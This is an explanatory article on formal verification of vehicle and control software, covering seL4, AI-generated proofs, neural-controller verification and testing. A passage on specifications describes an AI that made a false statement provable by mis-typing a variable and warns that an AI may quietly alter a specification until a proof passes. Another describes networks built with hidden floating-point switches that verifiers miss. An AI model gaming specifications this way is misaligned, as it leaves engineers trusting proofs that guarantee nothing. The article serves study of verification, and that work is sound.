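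On the helicopter, the HACMS engineers moved existing programs into separate compartments on top of seL4 rather than rewriting all the software. They allowed only the communication each compartment needed. The untrusted camera software, for example, ran in a compartment with its own copy of Linux.

In 2015, a team of professional hackers had six weeks to try to take over the helicopter, starting with access to part of its computer system. They could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation (Hartnett, 2016, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight test in February 2017 with attacks from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

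The trials are good evidence that the compartments worked, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody tried. The kernel proof matters more for those attacks because it covers every program that might run in a compartment. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware, the start-up code and the assignment of access rights are correct. If an engineer accidentally gave the camera software access to the flight controls, the kernel would allow that access.

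The proof also did not cover how the helicopter flew. The kernel does not check whether a GPS position is accurate or whether the flight controller uses the right formula. For a vehicle with a VeriPhy sandbox, a kernel like seL4 could supply the memory protection that Bohrer and colleagues had to assume. The sandbox would still need a separate guarantee that it gets the processor in time, because seL4's correctness proof does not limit how long kernel operations take.

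## What proving code costs and how much of the work AI does

seL4 is a good place to look for the price of a proof about code, because its developers kept accounts. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, broke down the work behind the first complete proof:

| Work | Effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | 4,900 lines |
| Prototype in Haskell, a functional language | 24 person-months | 5,700 lines |
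| C code | 2 person-months | 8,700 lines |
| Proof that the prototype follows the specification | 8 person-years | 110,000 lines |
| Proof that the C code follows the prototype | 3 person-years | 55,000 lines |
| Research, proof tools and reusable libraries | 9 person-years | – |

Including libraries and generated proofs, the proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covers. Over the full 20 person-years, the team proved 375 lines of C per person-year, fewer than two per working day. They expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof work, because the tools now existed.

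The verified seL4 kernel cost under $400 per line, excluding the one-off investment in tools, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team. A comparable kernel with no proof had cost a third to a half as much. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the same group, cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level. The proof was therefore cheaper for anyone who would otherwise have paid for that certification, but few developers of control software would have.

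Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports that CompCert, the verified C compiler, took 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. In an early version, 14 percent of the lines were the compiler itself and 76 percent were proof, so each line of compiler needed between five and six lines of proof. That is far fewer than seL4's 27, probably in part because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, which proofs can handle directly, while seL4 is C code full of pointers.

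### Why most control software stayed unproved

CBMC checked the 5,521-line cruise controller in six minutes. At the rate of the seL4-specific work, about 680 lines per person-year, proving the same code would take about eight person-years. CBMC was so much faster because it checked only one property, limited the number of loop iterations, and didn't compare the program with a full specification.

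Changes to the code also required more proof work. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined existing ones, writing it took a day and updating the proof took less than a week. But a new way for programs to reply to each other, which changed less than 5 percent of the code, took about one person-year of proof work because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. A redesign of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, took another nine person-months, as Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. A team that retunes its driving software every few weeks can't spend months updating proofs, so it makes more sense to prove the parts that rarely change, such as a kernel, a compiler or a monitor.

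The seL4 developers also wrote their kernel to make the proof easier. They avoided several common features of C, such as calls through function pointers, and limited the proof to a single processor. Most existing vehicle software would need rewriting to meet such restrictions.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In 2025, it was still unclear whether AI saved any of this work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an attempt to turn an old research paper into machine-checked mathematics with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude completed many difficult steps by itself, but the author thinks the project went more slowly than it would have by hand, because Claude's rare conceptual mistakes took so long to find and undo.

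Progress since then has been very fast. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean, a proof language, largely autonomously in 11 days.

A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries are ordinary software, and all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash.

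The researchers converted existing fuzz tests automatically into formal specifications. A fuzz test tries many inputs, whereas the corresponding proof covers all of them up to a size limit:

`for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally`

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of an array) and no failed assertion (a check the programmer put into the code). The guarantee covers the 239 entry points where fuzz tests call into the libraries, not everything the libraries can do.

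The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, in a modelled Linux environment. Because they start from the compiler's output, nobody has to trust the compiler, whereas users of CopilotVerifier do.

Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At that ratio, Claude's proofs are no more compact than seL4's, which people wrote.

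The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the format's published standard. So Claude can prove more than the absence of crashes, at least where someone has already written down exactly what the program should do.

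The guarantees don't cover problems caused by threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) or hardware errors. A car's software may well depend on threads and dynamic linking, and the corrupted flight-control data on the A320 is an example of a hardware error.

Another group has since done similar work for x86, a more common processor family. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program in 64-bit x86 machine code. Human experts guided the AI models. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, so the method is evidently not limited to simple processors, but verifying a vehicle's code on another kind of chip still requires a formal model of that chip.

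### A program that never crashes can still cause a crash

A program that uses the misprinted RSS formula can exit normally on every input, even when the gap it computes is too short. A program that ignores its input and always outputs "safe" can also exit normally every time.

"No crash" and "this vehicle keeps a safe distance" are different kinds of statement:

| | No crash | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
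| Subject | What happens inside the computer | The positions and speeds of two cars |
| Specification | Nearly the same for every program | Written for this vehicle, with values for ρ, a, b and B |
| Model | Processor and operating system | Also brakes, sensors, road and other drivers |
| Period covered | Until the program has handled one input | Every moment of the journey |
| Deadline | None | A late command can cause a collision |

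AI has done very well in the left-hand column, where one specification serves thousands of programs and a processor almost always does what its manual describes. In the right-hand column, someone has to work out a new specification and model each time, and may get them wrong.

Proofs that software won't crash would still be valuable in a vehicle. An attempt to prove that Ariane 5's inertial reference software could run without crashing on every input, not just at the speeds Ariane 4 reached, would have failed at the number conversion that overflowed.

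### Language models and equations of motion

Researchers are also applying language models to the work in the right-hand column. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) covers hybrid systems, like the corridor robot, and games, like those in the later ACAS X proofs. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) addresses an earlier step, turning a description of motion into a formal model.

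A mistake in the proof matters much less than one in the model. If an AI proposes a wrong invariant for the corridor robot, such as d ≥ εv throughout the motion, KeYmaera X rejects the proof and the AI can try again. If the AI writes d′ = −v for a wall that moves, KeYmaera X can't detect the error.

A faulty controller can exploit a correct model and still be proved safe. The car that accelerated towards an obstacle had a valid safety proof with the invariant x ≤ c. This invariant is just the safety requirement, so it is one of the first an AI would try. An engineer who asks only for a proof may therefore get one for a faulty controller. The request also has to include the extra obligations that Selvaraj and colleagues devised.

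### Does cheap proof make safe machines reachable?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that it does, or soon will. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool produced a Python program from the network that does the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can go much further. He wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them.

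The best argument on this side is that checking a proof is far easier than finding it. A small program can check millions of lines of proof that no person will ever read, so it doesn't matter whether an AI wrote them or whether anyone trusts that AI. A manufacturer could supply the proof with the product for the buyer to check. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the related argument that verification can now scale because AI automates its slowest part.

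Critics reply that the slow part is now describing the world and specifying what to prove. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives an example from biology, where specifying what harms people would require knowledge that nobody has. Its speaker welcomes verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

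This objection is too strong for vehicles. A safe-distance proof can use a limit, such as "the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²", instead of the complete physics of a tyre, and it covers every way of braking within that limit. Dalrymple and co-authors, who are also optimistic, explicitly ask for a model of the world and a safety specification alongside the proof. But Dickson is right that a prover can't establish whether the limit is true, because that depends on real roads and brakes.

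Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a more practical objection. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the answer, but they cite a benchmark in which AI models wrote formal specifications of real systems. The specifications scored near 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper.

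A vehicle engineer could easily get the same kind of answer. If the engineer asked an AI to model a particular truck's brakes, it might give the textbook version, in which the brakes respond instantly, unlike those of the real truck described earlier.

Tolmach and Klaus also describe an AI that had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable, as with the contradictory starting distances for the corridor robot. In another study they cite, 89.5 percent of an AI's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

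The specification of the seL4 kernel took 4 person-months and the kernel's own proofs took 11 person-years, so an AI that writes the proofs could remove most of the labour. But the human provers were also debugging the specification. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one, and about half of these related to bugs, such as missing checks on input. If an AI adjusts the specification by itself until the proof succeeds, the engineers may never learn of such problems. They need to settle the theorem's statement before the AI starts and approve every later change to it.

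Errors can also be in software that the theorem doesn't cover. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the term.

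The evidence so far suggests that the optimists are right about the cost of proofs and the critics are right about the main obstacle now. A software specification can at least be checked easily by running it against the real program. The Anthropic study included a new interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. Checking a model of a car's brakes is harder because it requires a driver to test a real car on a track, and some of the most important cases must be tested on ice.

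## Controllers that are neural networks

The methods for checking code work because parts of the code correspond to parts of a control rule. A neural network has no such parts. It is a long calculation, and training adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs score well on examples or in a simulator. In the common ReLU type, each unit (or neuron) multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or 0 if it is negative.

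A reviewer can find the line in the corridor robot's program that tests d ≥ εV. A neural network that had learned to stop in time might spread that behaviour over thousands of weights, with no single weight representing the stopping distance. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the values inside a network have no readable meaning, so nobody can split the network into pieces and reason about each one.

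Engineers therefore work with the network's inputs and outputs. They can monitor each output while the vehicle drives, or restrict the network to actions proven safe, which is called shielding. They can also try to prove in advance that the network stays inside the control envelope for every input.

### Three actions and three distances

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried all three approaches on a simulated motorway car. The task was a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference, which supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env. The network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate), and the car takes the one with the highest score.

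The team first proved a control envelope safe without any network. In the model, the controlled car shares a lane with another car, which may brake or accelerate at any moment within its limits. The controlled car decides at least once every T seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals. Its brakes may deliver less than full force, but never less than a guaranteed minimum. The team used KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip, unless a crash is already unavoidable at the start. The proof covers both following the other car and driving ahead of it.

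For a following car, the proof gives a minimum gap for each action. The formulas turn out to be the RSS distances. With both cars at 25 m/s and the values from the RSS example (T is 1 second), they are:

| Action | Gap must exceed | What the gap covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 39.1 m | The difference between the two braking distances |
| Idle | 64.1 m | The same, plus 1 second at 25 m/s |
| Accelerate | 78.1 m | The same, plus 1 second of acceleration and a longer braking distance |

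ModelPlex, the monitor generator, turned the envelope into a condition on the network's three scores. At these speeds, the scores must select braking whenever the gap is between 39.1 and 64.1 m, and must not select acceleration until the gap exceeds 78.1 m. A car that has always met the condition never reaches a state where braking is too late.

Suppose the gap is 70 m and the network scores accelerating at 0.6, idling at 0.3 and braking at 0.1. A monitor rejects accelerating and switches to its fallback, which is to brake. A shield rules out accelerating and takes the highest-scoring remaining action, idling. The shield in the study, Justified Speculative Control, therefore overrides the network less drastically than a monitor does. Developers can also use it during training.

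To prove the condition in advance, a network verifier searches the invariant for states in which the network picks a forbidden action. Many verifiers pass whole ranges of inputs through the network. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and a neuron that computes this sum and replaces negative values with 0 outputs a value between 0 and 2. If the final ranges are too wide to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the input range and tries again. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but a braking distance contains the square of the speed, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a tool that handles such terms.

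### A brake action that accelerates

Before verifying anything, the team examined the networks supplied with the case study and found that their actions didn't match the specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step of 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was doing 10 m/s and the target was 20 m/s, "brake" changed the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up.

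A proof based on the written specification would not have applied to those networks. The team trained a new network in a different simulator setting, where actions control acceleration directly.

NCubeV found that this network was unsafe too. In 3.6 hours, it listed 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose a forbidden action. Such a choice may not cause a crash, because the car ahead may never brake hard enough. The team therefore ran simulations from these regions. They found 538 crashes when the car ahead drove normally, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop.

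The simulator explains much of this. Its other cars follow a model originally developed to study traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also gave the network's car full braking force every time, although the specification allows for less, and probably started it from only a small part of the permitted states. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn what to do in an emergency.

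The team then tested the network in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, always starting from a state in which a crash was avoidable. The network crashed in 996 runs without protection and in none with the monitor or the shield. Either one also raised its average score on the simulator's measure of good driving from 5.4 to 16.5.

The monitor in these runs was a Python version of VeriPhy that applied the proved condition but lacked the original toolchain's proofs about arithmetic and compilation. The shield normally acts only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, but the simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states. The team therefore checked only whether the car was still within the invariant, and also loosened the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced impossible speeds. The absence of crashes is good evidence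 that the condition works, but the modified monitor and shield don't carry the full guarantee.

### Retraining on emergencies

For a second network, the team made dangerous situations much more common in training. They aimed to start at least 80 percent of runs from states in which the car could still avoid a crash, and in each control round another car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop. They also limited the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier, and fixed the car's braking rate at 5 m/s².

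| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, emergency stop ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The verifier found thousands of situations in which the second network crashed, although a developer who relied on the 1,000 test runs would have considered it safe. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which improves the average result over the situations that come up, so a network can score well and still choose wrongly in a rare combination of gap and speeds. Including more emergencies in training makes some of these combinations common but cannot cover all of them.

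The team checked the first network with two cars and the second with two to five, and made different assumptions about braking in each check. The lower half of the table therefore doesn't show that retraining made the network worse.

In 221 of the retrained network's crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked throughout, which the proof had ruled out. The cause was the simulator, which moves the cars in short time steps. If each step uses the speed at its start, a braking car travels too far. With ten steps per second, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 41 m instead of 40. The car ahead also travels too far, but by less if it is slower, so the simulated gap can close when the real one wouldn't. With shorter steps, braking throughout prevented the crash in all 221 cases, but the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost all of them.

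Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also concede that when a model and a simulator disagree, the model may be wrong. In this case, the written specification supported their model, but many projects don't have one.

### Connecting the network's numbers to the road

A safety proof uses metres and metres per second, but most networks take inputs that developers have scaled to a small range. The highway network receives the distance to another car divided by five times the top speed. With a top speed of 40 m/s, a distance of 60 m becomes 0.3. If an engineer enters the limits in metres, the verifier checks inputs around 60, which the network never receives, so the resulting proof can be correct but irrelevant to driving.

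The highway method also splits the argument between two tools. NCubeV checks that the network meets a condition, and KeYmaera X proves that any controller meeting the condition is safe. Daggitt and colleagues note that in this line of work people have to join the two results on paper, with no tool to check that both use the same condition.

Their own system, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the condition once and translates it into a training goal for the network, a query for a network verifier called Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover. The supported provers are Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

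The team's first example is a car in a crosswind. At each step, a network reads the current and previous sideways positions, s and s₀, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The sensor is off by at most 0.25 units, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step. The condition on the network is:

`if s and s₀ are between −3.25 and 3.25, then |c + 2s − s₀| < 1.25`

This is enough to keep the car on a road that extends 3 units either side of the centre. If the car's true position was p₀ and is now p, it would move by another p − p₀ in the next step if nothing changed. With the network's correction and the change in the wind, the next position is

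`2p − p₀ + c + (change in wind)`

The condition makes c almost equal to −2s + s₀, so c cancels 2p − p₀ except for errors of at most 0.5 and 0.25 from the two sensor readings, 1.25 from the network and 1 from the wind. These errors add up to at most 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25 units of the centre, so the condition applies again at the next step.

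Marabou has to check only the short condition, which requires no model of wind or roads. The theorem prover handles the induction over all future steps without analysing the network's internals. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four provers.

A second example, a device that doses an antibiotic, shows how Vehicle handles input scaling. The specification restricts the patient's temperature to 36.5–40 and age to 18–89, and applies these limits to a version of the network that includes the scaling, so the engineer can state the condition in ordinary units. Someone still has to make sure that the software on the real device scales its inputs the same way.

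The provers accept Marabou's result without checking it, so the proof relies on both Marabou and the Vehicle compiler being correct. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file so that an old result can't be reused for a retrained network. Daggitt and colleagues expect that provers will eventually check the verifier's proofs themselves, since some network verifiers can already produce them. Vehicle can express conditions with squared speeds, like those in the highway study, but it can't yet pass them to a verifier such as NCubeV because the tools lack a common format.

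### Networks that change with the processor

Many network verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network in a vehicle rounds at every step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier that doesn't account for rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this gap. One contains a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in exact and 64-bit arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. They used this neuron as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right 98.11 percent of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit.

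Other switches reacted to the order of additions, which can change a rounded sum. On the same graphics processor, one network got 98.11 percent of images right when it processed them ten at a time and 0.11 percent when it processed them one at a time. *TAO* (2025) adds that the order can depend on how the software combines and schedules operations, and that forcing a fixed order slows the computation and takes engineering effort.

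All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed the precision switch and the best-hidden order switch, although that order switch never activated in the eight computing environments they tried. Some of these verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They correctly bound the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's processor may compute a different output.

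These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding matters in normally trained networks. He tested a formally verified certifier that guarantees that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. He found false guarantees only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual limits on the size of a change, he found none for any test image.

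Murray then sabotaged a digit-reading network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors outweigh the small differences that decide the answer. The network's accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he found a similar image that the network classified differently. In a colour-image network sabotaged the same way, 7.9 percent of the guarantees were false.

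Murray also developed a certifier that accounts for rounding in the network. It calculates how much rounding could change the outputs and approves an image only if the highest score exceeds the others by more than that, much as HELIX adds a margin to its collision test. The certifier rejected all the guarantees he had shown to be false, takes milliseconds per image, and reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks he tried. A theorem prover has checked the theory behind it, but not the Python program that implements it.

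The highway car also picks the action with the highest score, so a similar margin could protect its choice between braking and idling. Szász and colleagues think verifiers will need to know the exact precision, rounding and order of operations. Knowing these details is more practical for a vehicle than for most software, because the manufacturer chooses the processor and can fix the order of calculations.

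### How large a network can be

The size of network that tools can verify depends on the claim. Each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0, so a network with 32 of them has up to 4.3 billion combinations of neuron states, and one with 300 has up to about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers exclude most combinations in bulk, which is easiest when the inputs vary only slightly.

| Claim | Network | Result |
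|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to one image don't alter the answer | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | Verifiers can prove this for some images |
| A car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Proved in 3 seconds |
| A quadrotor reaches its target height within 5 seconds | 3 layers of 64 neurons | Proved in 33 seconds |
| A spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 seconds | 2 layers of 256 neurons | Undecided |
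| A dosing device never exceeds a safe concentration | Layers of 128 and 64 neurons | Proved for all time |
| A motorway car never leaves the control envelope | 2 layers of 16 neurons | Disproved in 1.9 hours |

The image networks come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but its inclusion doesn't mean that a verifier solved every task for it. The networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system, have only 300 neurons each. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the organisers include networks with hidden faults, and they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

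The car, quadrotor and spacecraft results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) come from the tool CORA. CORA calculates everywhere the vehicle could go under the network's control, but only for a limited time and from a narrow range of starting states. In the cruise-control test, for example, the car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead brakes gently. In the spacecraft test, simulations looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the possible positions grew too large to be useful.

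Changing how a network is trained can shorten verification more than using a faster verifier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation network trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on ranges of states.

So far, the examples of proving a neural network controller safe in every state and for an unlimited time have used networks with a few dozen to about 200 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues say that the very large networks in many real applications still can't be verified this way. A monitor or shield doesn't have this size limit because it doesn't need to analyse the network.

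## What testing adds to a proof

A proof assumes that its model of the brakes, sensors and processor is accurate, whereas testing can use the real ones. Even so, 1,000 clean test runs can miss thousands of crashes, as the retrained motorway network showed.

### From a simulated car to a public road

Engineers usually do this in steps, and each step replaces a bit more of the simulation with the real thing:

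| Test | What is real | What is simulated | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Controller, vehicle and traffic, all as equations | The robot is safe because it never moves |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program, on a desktop computer | Processor, sensors, vehicle, traffic | The program contains a mistyped formula |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program on the vehicle's own computer | Sensor signals, vehicle, traffic | A control cycle takes 0.3 s where the proof allows 0.22 s |
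| Track | The whole vehicle and the road surface | Other road users | The brakes respond late |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Nobody wrote down a rule that drivers have to follow |

Simulated tests take few resources and are repeatable. One software-in-the-loop test at a response time of 2 seconds would expose the misprinted RSS formula if the tester works out the expected distance independently.

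Engineers learn little about whether a program will meet its deadlines by running it on a desktop computer, which is usually much faster than the vehicle's computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's computer receives artificial sensor signals and has to respond to them in real time. The European Space Agency committed to this kind of test after the loss of Ariane 5.

The full-size truck's controller kept a safe distance only in simulation, which shows why track tests are necessary. A proof that assumed the brakes respond instantly would still have succeeded.

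Driving on public roads also reveals requirements that nobody thought of. For example, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses. A proof of safe distance would probably not have prevented the fault, because a car can keep its distance from everything around it and still drive past a flashing stop arm. The RSS rule about hidden road users might have slowed the cars down beside the bus, but the law requires them to stop. Once somebody has noticed such a fault, a team can easily test for it, in this case by parking a bus on a track with its lights flashing. The corrected software needs that test too, since some of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said its fix was in place.

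### Searching for a violation

Testers who pick scenarios by hand or at random rarely hit the worst ones. A method called falsification uses a program to search for them systematically. The program scores each simulated drive by how close the car came to breaking a requirement, for example by the smallest difference between the actual gap and the required one, and then adjusts speeds and braking times to lower the score. Strauss and Mitsch propose combining falsification with their RSS monitors, which can supply such scores.

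The monitors also help to interpret a simulated crash. If a monitor raises an alarm before the crash, the controller or the simulated physics deviated from the model at that moment. If there is no alarm, the crash is possible in the model, and the engineer has to correct the model before trying to prove it safe. The translation into Python comes with a proof that any crash in the translated program is also possible in the model, so a developer can debug the model by running the program.

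In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues use an SMT solver for the search. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Here the conditions describe a drone's step-by-step movement, its battery, its altitude limits, and obstacles and no-fly zones whose positions the solver can vary within bounds. The solver looks for an arrangement and a flight that together break one of the mission's requirements. If it finds one, the team has a concrete scenario to replay. If it shows that none exists, the modelled mission cannot fail under any arrangement within the bounds, which no number of sampled tests could establish. The result still depends on an abstract model of the drone, and a model that moves in steps can miss a collision that happens between two steps, as with the robot and the thin post.

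A search finds crashes without showing how likely they are. To estimate their likelihood, engineers use importance sampling, which makes rare dangers more common in simulation and then corrects the results for this change. Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it can in one encounter in 100,000, and the controller crashes in one of every 50 such cases. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million encounters on average to produce one crash. If the simulator makes hard braking happen in one encounter in ten, a crash occurs every 500 encounters on average, and engineers count each one as 1/10,000 of a crash.

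The corrected estimate is right only if real drivers brake that hard once in 100,000 encounters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the things such methods typically depend on.

### Checking recordings against the model

A recording of the real system can show that a model is wrong. Suppose a truck is modelled with brakes that respond instantly. In the model, a command to brake at 4 m/s² reduces the truck's speed by 0.4 m/s over the next tenth of a second. If the log shows no change in that time, this single braking manoeuvre is enough to refute the model. The plant monitor makes the same check during the drive rather than afterwards.

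Software engineers call the technique trace validation. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), by the testing company Antithesis, applies it to two widely used libraries for the server protocol Raft. Researchers proved Raft's design correct long ago, yet Antithesis reports bugs in every major implementation it has tested. Programmers redesign parts of the protocol for speed, add extensions that no proof covers, or break an assumption without noticing.

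The Antithesis team had Claude Fable 5.2 derive a model of each library from its code, then checked whether the model allowed every recorded test run. Each mismatch pointed to a bug in the code or a gap in the model. The team fixed the code and the model until the model allowed every recorded run and the team could prove it safe. People reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include.

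Checking a model against recorded runs is a good remedy for the problem of AI-written textbook models that Tolmach and Klaus described. Such a model fails the check as soon as a run contains a step that the textbook doesn't allow. But the check covers only what happened in those runs, so a brake model that fits a summer's worth of logs may still be wrong on ice.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

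If a vehicle fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

`e^(−λt)`

A system that fails on average once in 10⁸ hours has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, of running for 10⁸ hours without a failure. A failure-free record of that length is therefore weak evidence that a system's failure rate is any lower. It effectively rules out a rate ten times higher, because a system with that rate would have a chance of only about 1 in 22,000 of producing the same record.

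To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test has to be long enough that a system with rate λ would pass it only 5 percent of the time. That takes ln(20)/λ hours, or about 3/λ:

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years |
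| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this kind of arithmetic to argue for RSS. They put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

Their figure is too low for 95 percent confidence, which would take about 90 billion miles. Their estimate for human drivers, one fatal accident in 30 million miles, is also rough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 US rate of about one death in 92 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle matches that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. The mileage approach is still impractical, since even 275 million miles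 is an enormous distance to test.

The RSS paper argues that if a single line of the planning software changes, test driving has to start again from zero, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. Old recordings don't help much with a new planner. If the new planner would have pulled out earlier, the other drivers would have reacted differently, and the recording doesn't show how.

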